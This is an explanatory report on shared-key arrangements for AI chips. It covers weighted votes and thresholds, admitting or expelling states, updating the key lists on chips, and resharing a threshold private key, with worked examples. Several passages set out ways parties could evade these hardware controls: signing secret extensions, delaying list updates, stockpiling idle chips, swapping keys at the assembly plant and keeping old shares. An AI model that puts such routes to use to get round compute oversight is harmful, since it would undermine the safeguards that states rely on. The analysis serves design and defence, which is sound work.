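# Admitting new states and reweighting votes in a shared AI chip key arrangement

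## What a shared AI chip key arrangement is and what can change in it

A shared AI chip key arrangement is an agreement between states covering the specialised chips that train and run large AI models. The chips accept new operating rules only when enough of those states have signed them. Every chip carries a secure processor, called the guarantee processor, that checks the signatures and enforces the current rules. The rules might cap the computing power used in a single training run, or require safety tests on a model while it trains. No state can change the rules alone, even for chips inside its own borders.

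The agreement therefore has to state which sets of members can produce a valid approval. Cryptographers call this the access structure, and here it consists of a list of members, the number of votes each one holds (its weight) and the number of votes an approval needs (the threshold). A signed change to the members, weights or threshold is an access-structure change, and any other signed change to the rules is a policy update. Members who pass a bad policy update can reverse it the following month, but after a bad access-structure change they may no longer have the votes to reverse anything.

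### Signatures, firmware and the guarantee processor

A digital signature depends on a pair of keys, which are two very long, mathematically related numbers. The owner keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. To sign a file, the owner's software computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single character of the file, and combines it with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone who has the file, the signature and the public key can check that the three match, but nobody can feasibly produce a matching signature without the private key. The file itself may be public. The signature shows that someone holding the private key approved exactly this file, but that person could be a thief who copied the key.

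Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that a state can show it signed an update by producing the signature, but showing that it did not sign would probably take hardware evidence from every device that holds its key. They also recommend signature schemes that a quantum computer could not break.

Firmware is the low-level code that runs a device's components. On ordinary devices, the manufacturer signs each version, and secure boot prevents the device from running firmware without that signature. Rollback protection stores a version number in secure memory so that the owner cannot go back to an older, less strict version that the manufacturer signed. On a device without special protection, an attacker can still make a false signature pass by disturbing the supply voltage at the exact moment of the signature check.

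In a shared key arrangement, a group of states replaces the manufacturer as the signer of new rules for the guarantee processor. This processor sits between the AI chip and everything outside it, where it can read the data and instructions going in and out and stop the chip from working. A sealed enclosure surrounds both. If sensors detect tampering, the enclosure's circuits wipe the secret keys inside and can also blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the chip. The processor needs only the members' public keys to check updates, so breaking open a chip does not let anyone sign new rules.

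### The FlexHEG proposal

The closest design to such an arrangement is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. An early memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), described rules that members would renew by joint signature and suggested that a concerted effort could produce convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. A longer interim report from the same month, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), proposed requiring any *k* out of *n* authorised parties to sign each new version of the firmware. A three-part study commissioned by ARIA, a British public research funder, followed in April 2025. Its overview, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), acknowledges that FlexHEG is "quite a novel proposal", particularly for international use.

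*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) sets out voting rules in its third part. They start from a small set of approvers, which are major states or blocs that must all sign every policy update. The factory writes their public keys into the guarantee processor during assembly. Smaller states could share one seat as a collective approver. Requiring unanimity makes abuse harder, because no group can pass a rule for its own political ends if another approver objects. It also slows the adoption of new rules and lets the approver least concerned about a risk decide how much of that risk everyone runs.

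The alternative is a vote, in which an update takes effect when it collects *k* of *n* votes. Some states may hold more votes than others, and Aarne and Petrie say a large multinational company might also gain a vote by bargaining. The threshold can also depend on the type of update. Petrie and Aarne suggest a supermajority for replacing the whole system and a smaller majority for adjusting a number within an agreed range.

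Both variants must make chip owners install rules they would rather avoid, so the proposal gives each update a limited lifetime, for example three months from release. A clock inside the device tracks the expiry date, and the chip locks if the owner has installed nothing newer by then. The first versions might last only a month, so that members could correct bugs quickly.

If the approvers cannot agree on the next update before the current rules expire, every chip locks. An approver that had secretly found a way round the controls on its own chips could then withhold its signature and shut down everyone else's. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a majority of approvers extend the current rules. If one signature were enough for an extension, an approver could sign a stricter update in public, sign an extension of the old rules in private, and keep using the old rules in some of its data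 centres. The chips there could not tell that newer rules existed. If an extension needed many signatures, a few approvers could refuse to sign and make demands. Among three approvers a majority is two, so any two could together block an extension to extract concessions from the third. Chips could report which version they are running, but an owner might claim that some chips had gone missing in transit. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's private key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs, but they leave this idea to further research.

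Instead of locking on expiry, a chip could revert to a baseline, which is a restrictive set of rules. The baseline might allow any computation on a small enough cluster of chips, along with particular models that the authorities had approved as safe. Petrie and colleagues compare it to a bill of rights because no later vote could take those uses away. For the same reason, members could not reliably fix a flaw in it. Aarne and Petrie expect a baseline to be too difficult for early versions of the technology.

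### Why major states would want a veto

Aarne and Petrie concentrate on the approver variant because they expect major states to insist on it. They argue that because no test can reliably show whether a rule is neutral, a coalition with enough votes could pass a rule that slows down a type of chip or AI model used mainly by one state, perhaps over a political quarrel or to force a leading developer to share its technology. A state without enough votes to block such rules would depend on the goodwill of the others, so a major state would bargain for what amounts to an approver's seat even in a system that nominally runs on votes.

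There are also arguments for letting a supermajority overrule any single state, and Aarne and Petrie make some of them. Such a rule is a check on concentrated power, and states might accept it if they were unsure which of them it would eventually be used against. A veto could also let a state that had broken the controls on its own chips stop the others from changing the rules that still bound them. The baseline would lower the stakes, since an outvoted state could fall back on it, but Aarne and Petrie doubt that a major power would accept being shut out of frontier AI research indefinitely. All of this is inferred from the design and untested by any actual negotiation, though it seems sound as far as it goes. It matters most for states that rely on one kind of chip or lead in one kind of model, because a hostile rule could single them out most easily.

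### Adoption by December 2026

FlexHEG is still a proposal. A search of news reports found no state or chip maker that had adopted shared signing by December 2026, though news reports would not cover unannounced work inside a company. When the 2024 interim report was published, a project was under way to build and test a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 a unit. The report described this prototype as a starting point for other researchers, lacking some of the security that the full proposal requires.

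Governments have cooperated on chips in other ways. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea, India and the United Kingdom, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) describes joint action against theft, smuggling and economic coercion, and mentions no shared keys. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, deals more directly with the hardware. According to the Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era*, it would require location checks on exported chips and oblige exporters to notify the US Commerce Department when a chip turned up outside its authorised destination. Exporters would report to only one government, and no other state would have a signature.

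There is even less between Washington and Beijing. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the two presidents agreed at their November 2026 summit that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI. Limits on chip sales to China remained a unilateral American decision.

### The running example

Suppose four founding states, A, B, C and D, hold 40, 25, 20 and 15 votes, 100 in all. A policy update needs 70 votes and an access-structure change needs 85.

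A member can block an approval alone whenever the other members together fall short of the threshold. With *n* votes in total and a threshold of *k*, a member of weight *w* blocks if *n* − *w* < *k*, or equivalently if *w* > *n* − *k*. A weight that large is a blocking share. For policy updates *n* − *k* is 30, and only A exceeds it. For access-structure changes it is 15, which A, B and C all exceed. D has exactly 15 and cannot block, because the other three hold exactly 85. (Aarne and Petrie put the requirement at "at least n-k votes", which is one vote too few, as D's position shows.)

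The weights are a poor guide to influence. A and B together have only 65 votes, and B, C and D together have 60, both too few for a policy update, so every update needs A and any two of the others. B therefore has no more influence over policy updates with 25 votes than D has with 15. For access-structure changes, A, B and C must all sign, and D's signature never makes a difference. The example lies between the two FlexHEG variants because it is formally a vote, but A is in effect an approver.

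If the founders also adopted the FlexHEG rule on extensions and let a simple majority of votes extend the current firmware, A could extend it with any one partner, and B, C and D could extend it without A. A's refusal to sign a new rule would then leave the old one running. Where the list of signers is part of the firmware, an extension also extends the existing distribution of votes.

### Four changes to the access structure

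Petrie and colleagues noted in 2024 that each update could rewrite the list of parties and the number of votes needed for the next update. They listed the implications as an open research question. Such updates include four kinds of change: adding a member (accession), changing the weights of existing members (reweighting), changing a threshold, and removing a member. In the example, each kind needs 85 votes, but their effects differ considerably. The table shows one instance of each, with thresholds set as fixed numbers of votes.

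| Change | Votes afterwards | Can block a policy update alone | Can block an access-structure change alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A 40, B 25, C 20, D 15 | A | A, B, C |
| E joins with 10 new votes | A 40, B 25, C 20, D 15, E 10 | nobody | A |
| 10 votes move from A to D | A 30, B 25, C 20, D 25 | nobody | A, B, C, D |
| Policy threshold falls from 70 to 60 | A 40, B 25, C 20, D 15 | nobody | A, B, C |
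| D leaves | A 40, B 25, C 20 | A, B, C | A, B, C |

When E joins, each founder keeps all its votes, but A, B and C each lose a veto. The total rises to 110 while the thresholds stay at 70 and 85. A can no longer veto policy updates, because the other four states now hold exactly 70 votes, and B and C can no longer veto access-structure changes. A threshold of "70 votes" has the same effect as one of "70 per cent" until a new state joins. Had the founders written the thresholds as percentages, the policy threshold would have risen to 77 (70 per cent of 110) and A would have kept its veto.

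Reweighting takes votes from one member and gives them to another, so the loser is easy to identify. Lowering a threshold can remove a member's veto without moving any votes. At a threshold of 60, B, C and D can pass policy updates without A.

A, B and C can expel D with their 85 votes. B and C then each gain a veto over policy updates, because the remaining members need both of them to reach 70 votes. Access-structure changes would need all 85 remaining votes. If C later withdrew and the update removing it did not also lower the thresholds, A and B would have only 65 votes and could never approve another change. A, B and C cannot be expelled against their will, because reaching 85 votes requires all three. If C stopped signing after a change of government, it would stay on the list and block every access-structure change, including its own removal.

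### Why fixed votes go out of date

Founders would presumably divide votes according to what each could contribute or withhold at the time, which would depend on its ability to make advanced chips and the computing power already in its data centres. Both change over time. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, that a generation of AI chips stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor goes on sale. The estimate assumes that the world's stock of computing power keeps growing at its recent pace, and slower growth would keep chips useful for longer. Even so, most of the chips that earned a founder its votes at the signing could be irrelevant to frontier work within about four years.

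Production also shifts, partly because governments push it to. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that Chinese buyers were ordering few of the American chips available to them while China built its own chip industry, which he said was "probably many years behind". Export policy also affects where the computing power ends up. In the same week, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Washington tightened its rules on Chinese firms' use of American chips in third countries, and President Trump suggested that Nvidia might be able to sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years.

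The set of states with a claim to a seat changes as well. Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group behind the November declaration, began in December 2025 with the United States and five partners. Ten more signatories, including the European Union, Germany and the Netherlands, joined at its 2026 summit, according to Mint's *India joins US-led pact to safeguard AI supply chains from China*. Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge of the group, said that the knowledge to design a chip, the machine that makes it and the port that ships it may all be in different countries. A count of finished chips would miss some of those contributions.

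Outdated votes matter because a chip-producing state can eventually leave the arrangement. Petrie and colleagues accept that it could do so gradually, by making chips without guarantee processors. A member has more reason to consider leaving as its production grows while its votes stay the same.

Suppose the founders' votes matched their shares of chip production at the start, and some years later A makes 25 per cent of the chips, B 25, C 20 and D 30. Under the original votes, D cannot block any decision alone and the other three can expel it, even though it is now the largest producer. A can still block every policy update alone. If the votes were changed to match current production, no founder could block a policy update alone. D would come closest, with 30 votes, one short of a blocking share. The change would take effect only if A signed it.

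## Adding a signer to chips that store a list of keys

The most direct way to build a shared key arrangement is to store every member's public key on every chip. Each state signs updates with its own private key, and the chip counts the signatures. Admitting a state means adding its public key to the list. This is difficult because every chip already in use has its own copy of the list, and accepts a new one only if enough signers on the old list approve.

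### How a chip counts signatures

Petrie and Aarne give pseudocode for the check in Algorithm 1. It takes four inputs: the update file, the signatures that arrive with it, the chip's stored list of authorised signers, and *k*, the number of valid signatures an update needs. Each signature comes with the name of its supposed signer, and the stored list gives a public key for each name.

The guarantee processor hashes the file and creates an empty record of valid signers. It then goes through the signatures one at a time. It skips a signature if the signer's name is not on the list or is already in the record, so no state counts more than once. Otherwise, it looks up the signer's public key and tests the signature against the hash. If they match, it adds the name to the record. The processor accepts the update as soon as the record holds *k* names, and rejects it if the signatures run out first.

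The processor adds a name to the record only after its signature passes the test. An attacker therefore cannot cancel B's approval by attaching a false signature in B's name, because the processor would discard it and still count the real one. However, the duplicate check compares names rather than keys, so if a list contained the same public key under two names, its holder would count twice. The Update Framework (TUF), a public specification for secure software updates, avoids this by deriving each key's identifier from a hash of the key.

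Algorithm 1 gives every signer one vote. With *k* set at three, B, C and D could pass an update without A, although they hold only 60 of the founders' 100 votes. For weighted voting, the list needs a weight beside each key, and the processor adds up weights where Algorithm 1 counts names:

```
total = 0
counted = empty set
for each (name, signature) attached to the update:
    skip if name is not on the list
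    skip if name is already in counted
    skip if the signature fails the test with that name's key
    add name to counted
    total = total + weight of name
accept the update if total >= threshold
```

If A, B and C sign a policy update, the total rises from 40 to 65 to 85 and passes the threshold of 70 with C's signature.

The founders could get the same result from the original Algorithm 1 by giving each state several keys. Their weights are all multiples of five, so A could hold eight keys, B five, C four and D three, with *k* at 14 for policy updates and 17 for access-structure changes. A state could give its keys to officials who vote independently. Aarne and Petrie mention this possibility but expect governments to make their representatives vote as a bloc. Multiple keys become unwieldy when a newcomer's votes are not a multiple of five. If a state joined with 12 votes, the members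 would need one key per vote, or 112 keys in all.

The processor also has to determine whether an update needs 70 votes or 85, but Algorithm 1 has a single *k* and treats the whole file as one block. The founders could keep the members, weights and thresholds in a separate file and require 85 votes to change it. Changes to the checking code need the same threshold, because otherwise 70 votes could install a version that ignores the member list.

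### From a new key to a new list

Suppose the founders agree to admit a fifth state, E, with 25 votes. E first generates a key pair inside a hardware security module, a device that signs files without releasing the private key. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, recommends such modules for keys that authorise chips, and encrypted backups in several distant places.

E then sends its public key to the founders and proves that it holds the matching private key by signing a long random number they choose. The founders check the signature with E's public key. E cannot reuse an old signature because the number is new. The founders should also confirm in person, or through another separate channel, that the key came from E's government.

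Skipping the proof could block changes to the arrangement. Suppose E submitted a public key after losing the private one, and the founders kept their thresholds at 70 and 85 per cent. With 125 votes in total, a policy update would need 88 and an access-structure change 107, but only the founders could vote, and they have 100 votes. Every policy update would need all four founders, because A, B and C together have only 85 votes. No access-structure change could pass, including one to remove E's useless key.

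Once E has proved that its key works, the founders draft a new list with E's key and weight, the thresholds and the next version number. A, B and C sign it, which gives the 85 votes required. D's signature is optional, and E's would not count because its key is not yet on the list. The founders publish the signed list, and chip owners install it. Each chip checks the signatures against its old list, writes the new one to permanent memory, and counts E's votes from then on.

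### If the threshold stays the same

Algorithm 1 takes the list of signers and *k* as separate inputs, and the TUF format stores the keys and the threshold in separate fields, so adding a name to the list does not change the threshold. If E receives 25 votes and the policy threshold stays at 70, the required share of the total vote falls from 70 per cent to 56 per cent. For access-structure changes, it falls from 85 per cent to 68 per cent.

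| | Votes needed for a policy update | Votes needed for an access-structure change | Can block a policy update alone | Can block an access-structure change alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before E joins (100 votes) | 70 | 85 | A | A, B, C |
| E joins, thresholds unchanged (125 votes) | 70 | 85 | nobody | nobody |
| E joins, thresholds raised in proportion (125 votes) | 88 | 107 | A | A, B, C, E |

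A loses the most if the thresholds stay the same. B, C and E hold exactly 70 votes and can pass a policy update against A's wishes. With D, they hold exactly 85, which is enough to expel A. When E joined with only 10 votes, A kept its veto over access-structure changes.

Raising the thresholds in proportion preserves the founders' vetoes but makes agreement harder. Before the accession, A, B and C could pass a policy update alone, but afterwards their 85 votes would be three short of the threshold. Any update without E's signature would need all four founders to sign. On joining, E would also gain a veto over access-structure changes, a power D has never had.

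The new list and the new thresholds have to take effect together, so both changes go in one signed file. If the chips installed the list first, A would lose its vetoes at once and would need the others to restore them. B and C could block this, because A, D and E have only 80 votes together. Installing the thresholds first would be worse, because the next access-structure change would need 107 votes while the founders held only 100. They could never admit E or change anything else about the membership.

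### Signatures from the old list and the new one

Work on TUF began in 2009. It built on research by Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel that had found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers, the programs that install and update software. TUF's most important file is the root file, which names the keys trusted for each task, including signing the next root file. Other keys sign the list of software that a computer may install. In a shared key arrangement, a change to the access structure would correspond to a new root file, and a policy update would correspond to new software.

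TUF requires a new root file to be signed by enough keys on the old list and enough keys on the new one. In the specification's example, version 1 has a threshold of two and version 2 a threshold of three, so version 2 needs signatures from at least two keys listed in version 1 and at least three listed in version 2. Someone whose key is on both lists signs once, and the signature counts towards both thresholds.

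Without the old threshold, anyone could write a list of their own keys, sign it with those keys and take over the chips. Code for Fuchsia, a Google operating system, checks the old threshold first when it receives a new root file.

The new threshold protects the members from a list that cannot work, because meeting it shows that enough keyholders on the list can sign. It would have stopped both of the founders' possible mistakes, since they could not have produced 107 votes before E joined, or afterwards if E had lost its private key. Algorithm 1 checks only the old list and would accept both files. The guarantee processor could catch both mistakes by running the weighted count twice, once with each list and its own threshold.

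E still has to prove separately that it holds its key. If the thresholds stay at 70 and 85, the signatures of A, B and C satisfy both lists, so the chips would install the new list even if nobody could sign for E.

Members can replace a stolen key in the same way. The TUF specification advises revoking stolen keys through a normal root update if the thief has fewer keys than the threshold, and says safe recovery is almost impossible if the thief has enough to meet it. Someone who stole B's key would have 25 votes and could not pass anything alone, so A, B and C could sign a list with a new key for B, with B using its old key for the last time.

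If B's private key is destroyed, nobody can change the list again, because A, C and D together have only 75 votes and cannot approve a replacement. Petrie considers an attacker who permanently disables the chips by destroying every authorisation key. An attacker could freeze the founders' list by destroying only one key, if it belonged to A, B or C.

### Chips already in use

Publishing a new list does not update the chips that store the old one. Some owners keep their chips off the internet for security, but Petrie and Aarne point out that updates can arrive through any channel, including a data diode, which lets data into a facility but not out. They also describe periodic licences that specify a minimum firmware version. A chip running anything older would stop working, so the members could use these licences to make owners install the new list.

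Until every chip has installed the new list, an update with the same signatures can pass on some chips and fail on others. Suppose the thresholds stay at 70 and 85, and B, C and E sign a policy update that A opposes. On chips with the new list, the update has 70 votes and passes. On chips with the old list, E's signature does not count, so the update has 45 votes and fails. An update signed by A, B and C would have 85 votes under either list. Members could reduce these disagreements by sending the new list with every later update and having chips install it first. Computers that use TUF already update the root file before anything else.

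An owner who dislikes the new list can put off installing it until the current rules expire. Aarne and Petrie note that where chips prevent rollback, a state might delay an update until the others had installed it, leaving its own chips as the only ones still able to break the new rules. After a new state joins, the same delay would stop the newcomer's votes from counting on those chips. Someone who controls the distribution of updates could also withhold the new list without stealing any keys, though the expiry date limits how long this works. Petrie and colleagues would make the interval between required updates adjustable, so the founders could shorten it before admitting a state. Shortening it doesn't help if A and one partner can extend the life of the old firmware, which contains the old list.

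Expiry also depends on how the chip measures time. Petrie and Aarne warn that if a chip counts processing cycles instead of using a clock, its owner can leave it idle and save the usage for later. A stockpile of such chips could run under the old list long after E had joined. They suggest requiring usage reports, which would at least make the unused chips harder to hide.

Rollback protection has to cover the list as well as the rules. Otherwise an owner could reinstall an older list after an expulsion and restore the expelled state's votes. An attacker might also combine current rules with an outdated list. TUF guards against similar mixtures of old and new files by signing a record of which versions belong together, and a chip arrangement could tie each set of rules to a list in the same way.

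The founders could still sign two different lists with the same version number, then publish the one that includes E and secretly install the one without E in their own data centres. Either list would have 85 valid votes on chips with the old list. Once a chip had installed one, it would reject the other, because TUF requires each root file's version number to be exactly one higher than the last. Since the version numbers would match, E would need the chips to report a hash of the list itself to tell which one they had installed. Aarne and Petrie's idea of keeping members' private keys in processors that number every signature would also help, if it could be made to work.

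The owner of a chip that has spent a year in storage may want to update it after its rules have expired. The guarantee processor must therefore be able to install updates while the AI chip remains locked. TUF allows an expired root file to authorise its successor and checks the expiry date only after the computer has reached the newest version available. If a chip held version 3 of the list and version 7 was current, it would install versions 4, 5, 6 and 7 in turn. Going straight to version 7 might fail if so many members had changed that version 7's signers held fewer than 85 votes under version 3. Someone therefore has to keep every old version available.

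The chain of versions also means that old keys remain dangerous. A thief who collected enough of the keys listed in version 3 could sign a false version 4 for any chip that had not yet updated to the real one. States that replace their keys should destroy the old ones.

### Keys hardwired into the chip

Updates can change the keys in a guarantee processor, but Petrie's embedded off-switch uses keys that nobody can change. It spreads up to 10,000 small circuits, called security blocks, through the AI chip. Each controls an essential operation, such as the direction data travels. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5 per cent of an Nvidia H100.

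When the chip powers on, each block has a usage allowance of zero. The block generates a random number and sends it to the authority that grants permission, which returns a licence signed for that number. A valid licence raises the allowance, and each authorised operation lowers it by one. The block stops the operation it controls when the allowance is zero. To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

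The blocks hold their public keys in mask ROM, read-only memory whose contents are part of the circuit pattern printed on the chip. Petrie prefers this to antifuses, tiny connections that a factory can set permanently after manufacture, because someone might set them wrongly by accident or on purpose.

No vote could add E to these chips. The founders could put E's key in the next batch, and Petrie already suggests using different keys for different batches to limit the damage from a theft. The old and new chips would then use different lists for as long as they ran. The exception is a design with one hardwired public key, where the members each hold a share of the private key. They could divide the private key into new shares (resharing) without changing the chips.

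Replacing the chips would be slow. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a new hardware mechanism would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace chips without it in frontier AI development, including one to four years to add it to all the leading designs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a similar estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms and another 4 years to deploy them widely enough. Changing a key in a finished design should take less time than adding a whole mechanism, but the older chips would not become obsolete any sooner, and E would have no vote over them while they remained in frontier work.

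Founders might welcome this permanence because no later coalition could expel them from the old chips or dilute their votes there. But they could replace a stolen key only by retiring every chip that relied on it. The two designs also differ in physical security. Ansari observes that thousands of blocks provide redundancy but are exposed across the chip, whereas a single guarantee processor is easier to enclose but creates a single point of failure. He places on-chip metering, including both designs, in the category of mechanisms that still need research and development and have no working prototypes.

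### The state where chips are assembled

*Resourced Authority* (2026), a model of how people affected by AI agents could help govern them, treats whoever holds the licence-signing key a device trusts as the governing authority. When chips store a list of keys, the assembly plant chooses the keys. The state that hosts the plant could pressure it to replace the founders' keys with the state's own. The state could then remove every limit from those chips, and the other members could not fix them with an update because the chips would reject their signatures.

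A host state could also leave E's key off new chips after E had joined. This would do only temporary harm as long as the rest of the list was genuine, because the chips would accept a properly signed list that included E.

Aarne and Petrie propose close supervision of production, with representatives of each major bloc present at the plant and someone other than the manufacturer testing the processors. Inspectors would also examine about one in a thousand finished devices in detail. If the plant had tampered with 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one. With 100 devices the chance falls to about 10 per cent, and the inspectors would still have to recognise the tampering in a device they sampled. They could also have every chip report a hash of its list, which would be easy and would catch careless mistakes, but a compromised processor might report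 a false hash.

They also suggest that rival blocs each supply a guarantee processor for the same device, and that the device lock if the two processors disagree. If each bloc also loaded the member list into its own processor, a false list in one would make them disagree when the next genuine update arrived.

With hardwired keys, control moves to the plant that prints the circuits. Every chip made from the same masks (the templates for the circuit pattern) has the same keys, so a detailed image of one chip reveals the keys for the whole batch. Inspectors would still have to check that the plant had not used a second set of masks. Keys written during assembly can differ from chip to chip, so a sample is weaker evidence about the rest of the batch.

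The state hosting that plant would also have more power over which states join. If D had the only plant able to make the chips, it could keep E out by refusing to print E's key, even though D's votes cannot block an access-structure change. If the list were updatable, A, B and C could add E's key without D's help to chips that had already left the factory.

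## Dividing one private key again among a changed set of states

Each chip can store a single public key for the whole group instead of a list of keys. Each state holds one or more shares of the matching private key, but none holds the whole key. Enough shares together produce one ordinary signature. To admit a state, the members divide the same private key among a new set of holders. The public key stays the same, so the chips need no update, and even chips with a hardwired key come under the new membership at once. But the chips have no record of the members, so they cannot distinguish a signature made with the new shares from one made with the old shares.

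### How shares work

Most of these schemes use Shamir secret sharing, which relies on the fact that *k* points determine a polynomial of degree *k* − 1. Two points determine a line, for example, and three determine a parabola. The secret is the height of the curve at zero, and each holder receives the height at one other point. Any *k* holders can work out the curve and read off the secret. With only *k* − 1 points, the holders learn nothing about the secret, because every possible value fits some curve through those points.

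The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a fixed prime number. If the prime is 23, for example, 27 becomes 4 and −4 becomes 19. Real systems use primes more than 70 digits long.

Suppose the secret is 5, any two of three holders should be able to use it, and all arithmetic is modulo 23. Two points determine a line, so the shares are points on the line *f*(*x*) = 5 + 3*x*, where the 3 is random. They are *f*(1) = 8, *f*(2) = 11 and *f*(3) = 14. Holders 1 and 2 recover the secret as 2 × 8 − 11 = 5. The multipliers 2 and −1, called Lagrange coefficients, depend only on which holders take part. Holders 1 and 3 would use 13 and 11 instead, since 13 × 8 + 11 × 14 = 258, which is 5 modulo 23.

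### Signing without rebuilding the key

If the members rebuilt the private key for every signature, whoever controlled the computer they used could keep a copy and sign alone from then on. Threshold signatures avoid this because each holder uses its own share to compute a partial signature, and anyone can combine enough partial signatures into a complete one.

The drand service, which publishes random numbers for anyone to use, works this way. It derives the numbers from threshold BLS (Boneh-Lynn-Shacham) signatures. According to drand's *Concepts*, the participants never see or use the whole private key.

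The same small numbers can illustrate this. Suppose the members multiply modulo 47, where the powers of 2 repeat every 23 steps, so exponents follow arithmetic modulo 23. The public key is 2⁵, or 32. If the hash of an update corresponds to the number 3, the complete signature is 3⁵, which is 8 modulo 47. Holder 1 publishes 3⁸ = 28 and holder 2 publishes 3¹¹ = 4. Anyone can then apply the Lagrange coefficients as exponents and calculate 28² ÷ 4 = 196, which is 8 modulo 47, so the signature is completed without anyone calculating the private key, 5.

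An outsider could find the 5 here by trying every exponent, but nobody knows a feasible way to find the exponent on an ordinary computer when the keys are of real size. The chip has to check that 8 is the same power of 3 as 32 is of 2. BLS uses special elliptic curves on which anyone can make that comparison without knowing the power. But a large quantum computer could recover the private key, so BLS would not meet Petrie and Aarne's recommendation on quantum-resistant signatures.

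Nobody has to know the private key at the start either. In distributed key generation, each founder chooses its own random polynomial and sends every other founder a point on it. Each founder's share is the sum of the points it receives. The private key is the sum of all the polynomials' values at zero, which nobody calculates. In drand's version, a participant that receives a faulty share complains publicly, and the sender must publish that share unencrypted so everyone can check it.

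The complete BLS signature is the same whichever holders took part, so an observer cannot tell from it whether B approved an update. A chip with a list of keys, by contrast, checks each state's signature separately. In drand, partial signatures do identify their signers, so states that wanted a record of who approved what would have to archive the partial signatures.

### Moving the key to new holders

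*Redistributing secret shares to new access structures and its applications* (Desmedt and Jajodia, 1997) describes how to move a secret from one set of holders to another without rebuilding it. The method was partly meant for organisations that decide by majority and keep admitting members, such as the United Nations. Each participating old holder treats its share as a secret and divides it among the new holders, using the new threshold. Each new holder combines the sub-shares it receives, using the Lagrange coefficients of the old holders who took part. The old holders then erase their shares.

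Suppose the three holders want to become four, with any three able to sign. Old holders 1 and 2 carry out the resharing. Because the new threshold is three, each needs a polynomial of degree two whose constant term is its own share. Holder 1 chooses 8 + 2*x* + 3*x*² and holder 2 chooses 11 + *x* + 4*x*². The table shows what each new holder receives and calculates, modulo 23.

| | New holder 1 | New holder 2 | New holder 3 | New holder 4 |
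|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-share from old holder 1 | 13 | 1 | 18 | 18 |
| Sub-share from old holder 2 | 16 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| New share (twice the upper number minus the lower) | 10 | 19 | 9 | 3 |

The new shares all lie on the curve 2(8 + 2*x* + 3*x*²) − (11 + *x* + 4*x*²) = 5 + 3*x* + 2*x*². Its value at zero is still 5, but the coefficient of *x* is 3 again only by coincidence. New holders 1, 2 and 3 have Lagrange coefficients of 3, −3 and 1, so their shares combine to give 3 × 10 − 3 × 19 + 9 = −18, which is 5 modulo 23. If they sign the same update, their partial signatures are 17, 18 and 37, which combine to give 8, as before. The chip checks the result against the same public key, 32.

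Old holder 3 took no part, so the resharing would have worked even if that holder had been offline or opposed to the change. Any set of holders large enough to sign can also reshare the key, and the chips cannot enforce a larger majority because they receive no information about the resharing.

Desmedt and Jajodia found that with RSA, a widely used older signature scheme, the shares grow longer every time the holders redistribute them. The shares do not grow in schemes such as ElGamal and DSS, where the range of possible private keys is public.

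### Checking the sub-shares

A single dishonest holder can ruin this version of resharing without anyone noticing. Wong, Wang and Wing pointed out this flaw in 2002 in *Verifiable Secret Redistribution for Archive Systems*. Suppose old holder 2 starts its polynomial from 12 instead of 11. Its sub-shares are still consistent with each other, and the new holders calculate shares of 9, 18, 8 and 2. Any three of these shares give the same secret, 4, which is wrong. Every chip will reject every signature the new holders produce, and if the old holders have already erased their shares, nobody can ever update the chips again.

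An earlier technique, Feldman's verifiable secret sharing, catches only inconsistent sub-shares. Each old holder publishes 2 raised to the power of each number in its polynomial, and the new holders check their sub-shares against these values. Wong and colleagues added a comparison with the public key. Working modulo 47, honest holders publish 2⁸ = 21 and 2¹¹ = 27 for their shares, and 21² ÷ 27 gives 32, the public key. If the second holder used 12 instead of 11, it would publish 2¹² = 7, and 21² ÷ 7 would give 16, which doesn't match the public key.

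This comparison shows that someone has cheated but not who, so the members may have to start again with a different set of old holders. By Wong and colleagues' formula, a scheme in which any five of ten can sign could need up to 246 restarts. If the members keep a public value for each old share, they can identify the cheater, because they can see that holder 2 should have published 27. In drand, anyone can calculate each member's value from the group's public data.

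Recent protocols include similar checks. *Pivot* (2026), which covers servers that jointly compute a function with a shared key, requires each old server to prove that it is resharing its true share. The new servers then sign a certificate for the public values of the result. *Giskard* (2026), a system for training machine-learning models across many computers, uses error correction, which identifies and corrects false sub-shares using those from honest holders. This requires many more sub-shares than the minimum needed to recover a value. Giskard has enough because about a quarter of a committee can recover its value. The founders want to require 70 per cent, which would leave too few extra sub-shares for error correction.

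*How to reshare a secret* (2024) explains that the new holders must also agree on which old holders' contributions to combine. If new holder 1 combined sub-shares from old holders 1 and 2 while new holder 2 combined those from old holders 1 and 3, their shares would lie on different curves and not work together. States could guard against most of these mistakes by having the new holders sign a harmless test file and checking the signature against the chips' public key before anyone erased anything.

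### Old shares and erasure

After the resharing, old holders 1 and 2 can still recover the private key by calculating 2 × 8 − 11 = 5. They can also keep signing updates with their old shares, and chips will accept those updates because the public key has not changed. Founders who had admitted E in this way could carry on as though it had never joined. The old distribution of votes ends only when enough members destroy their old shares, whereas on a chip with a list of keys, installing the new list would end it.

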